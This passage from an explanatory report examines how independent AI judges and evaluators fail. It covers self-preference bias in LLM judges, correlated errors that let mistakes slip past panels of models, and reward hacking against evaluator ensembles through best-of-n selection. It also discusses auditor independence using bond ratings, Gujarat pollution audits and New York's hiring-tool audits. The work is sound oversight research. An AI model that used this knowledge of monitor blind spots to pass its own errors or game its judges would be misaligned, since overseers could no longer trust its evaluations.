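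*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether giving judges precise criteria removes the remaining bias. The judges used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that an output should meet. The researchers chose criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether a piece of code passed a particular test. Twelve models judged the outputs by reading them. For each judge, the researchers divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

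On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the highest was 1.47 and only two results were statistically significant. The ratios for code varied more. GPT-5's was about 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78, and the largest Qwen 3 model's was 0.83, so it was slightly harder on itself than on others. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks because its verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so it probably passed very few of other models' failures. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20.

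Good programmers' mistakes may also be subtler and harder for anyone to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the code by how often the 12 judges had assessed it correctly and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest group. General difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But code that most judges find easy may still contain a mistake that GPT-5 does not recognise, so this control is weaker than comparing two wrong answers to the same question.

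The bias also affected scores on HealthBench, a test of medical chat whose criteria include matters of judgement such as tone. Compared with a panel of five models, and after allowing for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself more than four extra points out of 100. That could easily decide which of two leading models comes out on top. The smallest Gemma model, from Google, gave itself nearly 11 extra points, while the Llama models tended to be stricter about their own failures than about other models'. (The panel's verdict was only a substitute for the truth, since nobody had an answer key for tone.)

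### When a model only has to accept a correction

A reviewer's comments are useful only if the author acts on them, and a model that strongly prefers its own work might refuse valid corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models do this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Four mid-range models wrote texts according to instructions, and a program identified drafts that broke an instruction, for example by leaving out a required word. The researchers then found a small edit and used the same program to confirm that it would fix the fault without breaking any other instruction.

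The model that wrote the draft decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither model was told that the edit had passed a test. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more).

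The outsiders were a poor basis for comparison because some were much stricter than others. Their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, while those of the four groups of authors ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%. A strict comparison model could mask a small bias among the authors. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects below about 13 points.

The authors' reasons for rejecting edits were also fairly sensible. In 38 of 39 rejections they pointed to a flaw in the edit, and in the other they simply preferred the original. One author complained that an edit put the required name into a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. The program did not test for rhyme, so the author may have been right to reject the edit.

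The studies are easier to reconcile once their questions are side by side.

| Study | What the judge had to do | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Mark a solution right or wrong | Solutions by the judge, its relatives and unrelated models | Self-checks improved answers least |
| Jin and colleagues | Accept or reject an answer about a medical image | The judge's own errors and other models' errors | Odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for own errors |
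| Roytburg and colleagues | Choose the better of two answers | The judge's inferior answer and another model's inferior answer to the same question | 10.4% of apparent self-preference remained |
| Pombal and colleagues | Decide whether an output met a criterion | Failures by the judge and by unrelated models | Ratios from 0.83 to about 20 on code, and close to 1 for most judges on simple instructions |
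| Guey and Bougault | Accept or reject a correction | The author and an outsider judging the same edit | No detectable difference |

The edit showed Guey and Bougault's models the fault, while the models that judged medical images had to find it themselves in an image they had already misread. A model may well accept a correction to a mistake it would never have noticed. Anthropic's coding system relies on something similar when its evaluator reports specific faults to the agent that wrote the program.

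The difficulty of the task explains more of the disagreement. Guey and Bougault took their writing instructions from the same collection that Pombal and colleagues used, and both teams found little self-preference on them. It is easy to check whether a text follows an instruction such as writing in capital letters. Predicting whether a program will pass a test is harder, so a model judging its own program has more room to rely on the same assumptions that shaped the program.

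Pombal and colleagues found that a judge showed much stronger self-preference when it compared two whole outputs than when it worked through a list of criteria. Most older experiments used such comparisons without matching the answers for difficulty, so they probably overstated the bias.

These studies give good evidence that models miss many of their own errors, but weaker evidence that favouritism is the cause. A self-check that misses errors is unreliable whatever the cause, so there is still a practical case for a separate checker. But if blind spots cause most of the missed errors, a second copy of the same model is a poor choice of checker.

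### A fresh context, a different model or a check against facts

The easiest way to separate a checker from a producer is to start a new session with the same model. This removes the record of the earlier reasoning, which might otherwise lead the model to repeat it. But the models in *Verification Mirage* accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers even with a fresh context, and they usually made the same mistake again when the earlier answer was hidden. None of the five studies compared checking in the original session with checking in a new one, so a new session may still help somewhat, but there is little reason to expect it to make a model catch the errors it consistently misses.

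Using a different model has better support. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, particularly when the checker's solutions were unlike the solver's. Checkers from the solver's own family helped less, so a firm that buys a larger or smaller model from the same family gets only part of the benefit. Different models can also make the same errors, which limits how much switching models can achieve.

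When Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from different families by vote, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The benefit came mainly from including good judges and less from the variety of families, so adding a weak model just because it comes from a different family may do little good. They also found more self-preference on criteria where judges often disagreed, so a developer could use disagreement to decide which verdicts a person should review.

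A judge checking the invoice program against facts would compare its totals with totals worked out by hand. A model could do this even if it had written the program, provided that the correct totals came from somewhere else and a mismatch automatically meant failure. Clear criteria alone are not enough. The judges in the rubric study had objective criteria for the code, but they decided whether it met them by reading it. If they had run the tests, GPT-5's opinion of its own code would not have affected the result.

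Jin and colleagues tried to build such a check for medical images, where no program can supply the answer. Their method, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout and reviews only the answers that it has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it turns the difference into a narrow question about the image, such as which side an abnormality is on.
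2. A fresh copy of the model looks at the image and answers only the narrow question, without seeing either of the earlier answers.
3. The model decides which of the two answers this observation supports. It withdraws its approval unless the observation supports the original answer.

MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the strongest existing method. (The paper's summary gives a smaller reduction, of 14.6 points.) The published averages imply that it also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% compared with about 74%. At these rates, switching to MirageCheck would raise verifier gain from about 6 points to about 11 for a model that answers 41% of questions correctly, roughly the study's average.

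The method also kept self-checking from lowering accuracy. When models used ordinary self-checks to revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it stayed at about 41%. So a model can become a better judge of its own work if it bases its verdict on a specific observation. But that observation still came from the model that had misread the image. A check that passes nearly 40% of wrong answers is also far too weak for medical use. The study did not test whether a different model would have made better observations.

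### Separation does not supply competence

All these remedies assume that the checker can recognise a good answer. The best AI models can barely do so for some work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, which has no answer key. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident that one was better.

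The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. All the other models they tested, including ones from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies, scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, that range runs from about 40% to about 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

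An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Judges from other companies were more independent of the author than Fable 5 was, but they did no better. Some of the judges' mistakes came from the way they judged. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. Against their instructions, models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs.

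Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time about proposals written for the same question. The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher saw a clear difference. A developer that wants a second opinion on a research plan would still do better to ask an experienced person than any of these models, but it should probably ask more than one person.

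## Whether separate checkers make separate mistakes

A second checker helps only with errors that the first one misses and the second one catches. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. The share that gets past both is

*p² + r p(1 − p)*

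The first term is the overlap that chance alone would give, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each checker misses 10% of errors, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation *r* | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The extra share of errors caught, *s*, in the cost rule for separate checks falls from 9% at *r* = 0 to 4.5% at *r* = 0.5, so an error must cost twice as much to justify buying the second check.

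Small correlations matter most when misses are rare. If two independent checkers each miss one error in 1,000, they will both miss the same error one time in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 between their misses raises that to about 11 in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers have long tried to get independent errors by having several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority output. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

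Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs make separate mistakes. Students at one university in Virginia and one in California wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

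Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Preliminary analysis showed no common fault confined to one university, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. They suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

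The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They called the student programmers' methods casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and said that their experiments had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had never tested for statistical independence. Counting identical faults was no substitute, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by methods close to the critics' own, had also found that failures were not independent.

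Knight and Leveson also answered the objections about scale and diversity. Both sides' programs were tiny by industrial standards, and UCLA's longer specification dictated algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. They conceded that using students was a real weakness of all these experiments. However, the one Californian participant in their experiment with more than ten years' professional experience made errors that caused failures on the same inputs as the errors of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

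These answers are convincing about independence, but the reply's own figures show that voting still removed most failures. A single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates published for the 27 programs, the vote would have failed on about one.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. Engineers also can't measure the correlation and allow for it in life-critical systems, which need extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

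### AI programmers and the same specification

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents. The 69 attempts used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 entry tests. In a million test cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

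Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The specification requires a test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared across languages and agent systems.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting helped much less with mistakes the programs shared, and the worst trios still failed on 419 cases.

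In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 224 programming problems and twelve models. They compared how much voting among programs improved reliability with how much it would have if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected from independent failures when they came from different models, but only 24% when they all came from one. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second check would be most valuable.

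### When models choose the same wrong answer

When a question has several possible answers, two models can both be wrong without making the same mistake. A checker that solves the problem itself will flag a wrong answer that differs from its own, but it will accept one that matches.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models in pairs and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the public leaderboard Helm, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where random choice would give about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

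The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a measure called CAPA:

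*CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Two independent models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91% instead, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

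Goel and colleagues found that nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's own, as measured by a score called CAPA, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

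That trend may not hold for every kind of work. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, and the weaker ones resembled each other most. The studies measured different things, since a failed program test does not show whether two programs gave the same wrong output. None of the three tested the best models of late 2026, so it is not yet known whether those share more errors or fewer.

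### How much is just difficulty

Two models can make correlated errors without having anything in common. Suppose that half the questions in a test are so easy that every model gets them right, and that on the other half each model has a 50% chance of being right. Each model gets 25% wrong overall, so if their errors were uncorrelated, two models would both be wrong on 6.25% of the questions. They are actually both wrong on 12.5%, a correlation of one third, entirely because the test mixes easy and hard questions.

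In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) base a serious objection to the 2025 studies on this. (Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.) When they reanalysed data from the same leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

The correction infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this problem in the same paper. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among those models shrank to noise, and it grew again as they added other companies' models to the comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

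When a firm looks for a remedy, it matters whether AI models share a blind spot or the case is hard for everyone. A person may catch an error caused by the models' blind spot, but may also miss an error in a case that is hard for everyone.

A faulty answer key could also make models look wrong on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

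### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often use a panel of AI judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, warn that each extra vote adds less information when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. They cite Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families and found that nine judges can provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

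The calculation uses a formula from survey statistics:

*effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. Averaging *n* independent judgements divides the variance of the random error by *n*, but averaging correlated judgements divides it only by the effective number. The nine judges count as nine if *r* = 0 and as one if *r* = 1.

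When the judges had to choose the better of two chatbot answers, *r* was 0.44, so the effective number was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99. In Kohli's main test, which asked whether one sentence followed from another, *r* was 0.391 and the effective number was 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is about 2.3 when *r* is 0.44.

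The panel got 72.0% of the sentence questions right. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates got about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on the other three tests the best judge beat the panel, though a user would need an answer key to identify that judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

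Kohli also tested whether question difficulty explained the shortfall, measuring difficulty by disagreement among 100 human annotators rather than inferring it from the models. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the main test, or 13.5% when it was graded more finely. Even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

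Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel outperformed each of its members, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. It used the same three collections of sentence questions as Kohli, so the two studies are not fully independent.

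Li and colleagues also found that a panel's value depends on what it is used for. When they measured how well the 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent human labels. "Two votes" is a reasonable summary for right-or-wrong verdicts on these tests, but the figure can differ for other uses. Kohli tested only tasks with a few fixed answers, and points out that the correlation could be different for reviewing code or long texts.

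Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel of judges cannot detect its shared errors from its own scores. Suppose three judges each give an answer 9 out of 10. The scores would look the same whether the answer deserves a 9 or deserves a 5 and all three judges overrate it by four points. Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they do not share. The problem gets worse if a model writes many answers and submits the one the panel scores highest, because this selection favours answers that benefit from the shared error. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, the upper limit on the expected exaggeration from such errors grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 73%.

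### What reduces shared error

The most popular way to avoid shared mistakes is to use a checker from a different company, but this helps less than its popularity suggests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims. In one version of the test, which read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

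The joint-miss formula explains why. For checkers that miss different shares of errors, *p₁* and *p₂*, it becomes

*p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))*

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and *r* falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of errors that both miss falls from about 4.2% to 3.3%. If *r* stays at 0.36 but one checker improves to miss only 5%, that share falls to about 2.9%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than an equally accurate one from a different family.

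Gorbett and colleagues' result is less encouraging than Lu and colleagues' finding that cross-family checks produced the largest gains. But the models in Lu and colleagues' study judged each other's solutions, while both models in Gorbett and colleagues' test judged fixed claims that neither had written.

Model families are also only a rough stand-in for training data, which companies seldom disclose in full. *SynthAVE* found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's main test, the gap was about 0.05, and the most correlated pair was a Claude and a Gemini model. Different training data could plausibly make models' errors less correlated, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect. The closest evidence is earlier work cited by Afrin and Shihab, in which panels of judges resisted exploitation better if the judges already differed before their final stage of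 training. Those panels still kept the errors that all their members shared.

Choosing checkers by the mistakes they make works better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two strong but redundant members with weaker ones. One of their measures of diversity rose by 25–56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. A developer can use this method only if it has enough cases with known answers to see which ones its judges get wrong.

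Giving checkers different instructions has done little. Rewording the prompt left Kohli's effective number almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. Giving them different information is more promising in principle. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two separate specifications and compared them mathematically, which exposed faults in the specifications before anyone had written the programs. By analogy, someone checking the small firm's invoice program should read the tax rules rather than the firm's summary of them. The studies of AI judges gave every judge the same material, so we can't tell from them how much this would help.

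Checkers that use different methods may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models, which reason in words before they mark an answer, with "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For another, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

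The Decider is a language model that Perplexity adapted for this work, so the two methods had much in common. Most of the judges also gave lower marks than the human raters did, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect a stricter marking standard. Still, sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend comparing a panel with outside evidence of quality, ideally from very different sources, such as an exact test and a judge kept out of the panel. Logic can supply a small part of this evidence. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, we know without an answer key that both have made an error. But if both accept only the false statement, this check can't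 distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

Tests against the world should do better, because whether a bridge holds does not depend on what any checker believes. But people write the tests, and they may share the programmers' misunderstandings. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

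### Human evaluators with the same tools

Human experts are the obvious alternative to another model. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tests, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the comparison is biased in people's favor because the answer key was the majority view of the same annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer. The missile programs show that people working thousands of miles apart can make the same mistake.

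Evaluators of AI models may also make the same mistakes if they rely on the same benchmarks. Suppose two firms separately run the same test of dangerous biological knowledge. If the test omits an important danger, or if its questions were in the model's training data, both firms will misjudge the model in the same way, even if their contracts, funding and staff are entirely separate.

Shared AI tools can also lead separate checkers to make the same mistakes. An outside evaluator that uses the developer's own model to grade thousands of answers may introduce the bias that Kim and colleagues found, in which a grader overrates weaker models from its own company. Answer keys can be biased in the same way. Kohli avoided a newer version of the chatbot benchmark because AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude, had supplied some of its labels, so models would have been judging related models against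 labels that also came from related models.

The size of this problem among real evaluators is open to debate, since the experiments measured programmers and models, not evaluation organisations. A regulator could measure it by planting known faults in a model and recording which ones each evaluator misses. If two evaluators each miss 10 of 100 faults and their misses are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they have six in common, *r* is about 0.56, and the second evaluator has found only four of the ten faults the first one missed.

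## Whether evaluators stay independent of those who choose and pay them

Planted faults can show which dangers an evaluator misses, but much less about those it notices and leaves out of its report. An evaluator has a reason to omit dangers if the developer it judges also chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year.

### How payment can bend a verdict

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious danger in a model. If it reports the danger in full, the developer is more likely to hire someone else next time. If it passes the model, it keeps the client, but the truth may come out later. Honesty pays only if

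*g × P > d × V*

where *g* is the chance that someone discovers a false pass, *P* is what the evaluator then loses, *d* is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing the client, and *V* is the value of that client's future business.

If *V* is $1 million and *d* is 40%, honesty costs the evaluator $400,000 on average. If outsiders discover only 2% of false passes, the penalty must exceed $20 million to outweigh that loss, which is more than a small evaluator owns. If someone rechecks enough of its work to discover 20%, a penalty just over $2 million is enough. If the developer has no say in who evaluates it, *d* falls to zero and even a small penalty makes honesty the better financial choice.

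Developers can also get a lenient verdict even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators use different methods, and each has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that can consult all five and publish only one report will therefore usually have a favorable one to publish.

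Rating agencies' concern for their reputations may have limited the inflation of bond ratings, but it did not prevent it. Reputation is the safeguard usually cited for evaluators, because nobody values a certificate from a firm that passes everything. Until 1974 Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings, while its rival Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. Then Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had been stricter, but after the change its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase occurred only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest because they promised higher fees or were of lower quality.

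### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Its regulator required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with these features:

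- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory controlled none of their income.
- Independent technical teams measured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, a kind of air pollution, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as invented readings probably would. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with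 good ones.

The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system. If pollution follows a bell curve, that is like a typical factory moving from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The reductions came mostly from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could order them to close.

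Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much either random assignment or repeat checks would have achieved without the other. The bond ratings suggest that the source of payment matters by itself. The formula suggests that the measures reinforce each other, because random assignment reduces *d* and repeat checks raise *g*.

### Random inspections in California

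A government can also send its own inspectors, whom the company neither chooses nor pays. California's workplace safety agency did this in high-hazard industries and picked some of the workplaces at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 of the randomly picked workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

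Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers estimated the saving at about $355,000 per inspection over several years, counting medical costs and lost earnings. They found no detectable effect on jobs, sales, credit ratings or business survival, though a study of this size could miss a small effect.

The study compared inspection with no inspection, so we can't tell from it whether a private auditor would have done as well. It does show that unannounced checks by a public body can change what companies do, even when most of them aren't inspected in a given year.

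More inspections do not always help, though. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report that doubling the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories in Gujarat improved compliance only slightly. The regulator was already sending its own inspectors where it expected the worst violations, and the extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters.

### What carries over to AI

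The same incentive applies to AI evaluators, since developers mostly choose their own. In one respect AI evaluators are under more pressure than the auditors in Gujarat, because they mostly depend on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models. Once the law had given a Gujarat auditor entry, the auditor could measure a chimney without the owner's goodwill. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would not help those a developer could still shut out, or those working under terms like METR's, which let Anthropic veto the whole review.

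Measurement carries over less well to AI. In Gujarat the law set a limit, both teams used the same kind of instrument, and a large gap between two readings was good evidence of a false report. AI has few such limits. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology's guide to current American schemes, notes that evaluations that measure what assessors want remain very hard to build, and that there is little agreement about which risks are most important. Two careful evaluators can therefore disagree about the same model.

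A repeat check could still expose an evaluator that invented its results or skipped tests it claimed to have run. It would be less likely to catch an evaluator that ran every test properly but chose easy ones. A bonus for agreeing with the repeat check, like the one in Gujarat's second year, might even push evaluators towards conventional tests. It would be better to base pay on finding faults that the regulator has secretly planted, at least for the dangers that somebody knows how to plant.

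Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and enough auditors to draw names from a pool. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and perhaps two or three organisations can test them for some dangers. Random assignment would still stop the developer from choosing its evaluator, but the same few people would keep dealing with each other, and an evaluator's staff might hope for jobs at the companies they judge. The truthful reports in Gujarat also reached a regulator with the power to act, and without one an honest report may change very little.

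### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial AI systems on a large scale. Under its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio:

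*impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often*

If a tool selects 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish that ratio and keep using the tool, although the figure could help a candidate who sues for discrimination.

The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Within those limits, the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

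Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, the city's rules read that phrase narrowly, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer that posted nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

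*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. It attributes the law's narrow definition, which let most companies consider themselves exempt, to industry lobbying. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) likewise judges that the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

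Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, covering the law's first two years. The department relied on complaints and had received two. When the state's auditors phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

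That last comparison is a repeat check like the ones Gujarat used, but it exposed a regulator. Most employers in New York never had an audit, so the city's experience doesn't show that independent audits of AI fail. The city let employers decide whether the audit requirement applied to them, and then seldom checked their decisions. Thresholds based on computing power and spending, as in Anthropic's proposed law, would leave a developer much less to decide.

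### Markets in private regulators

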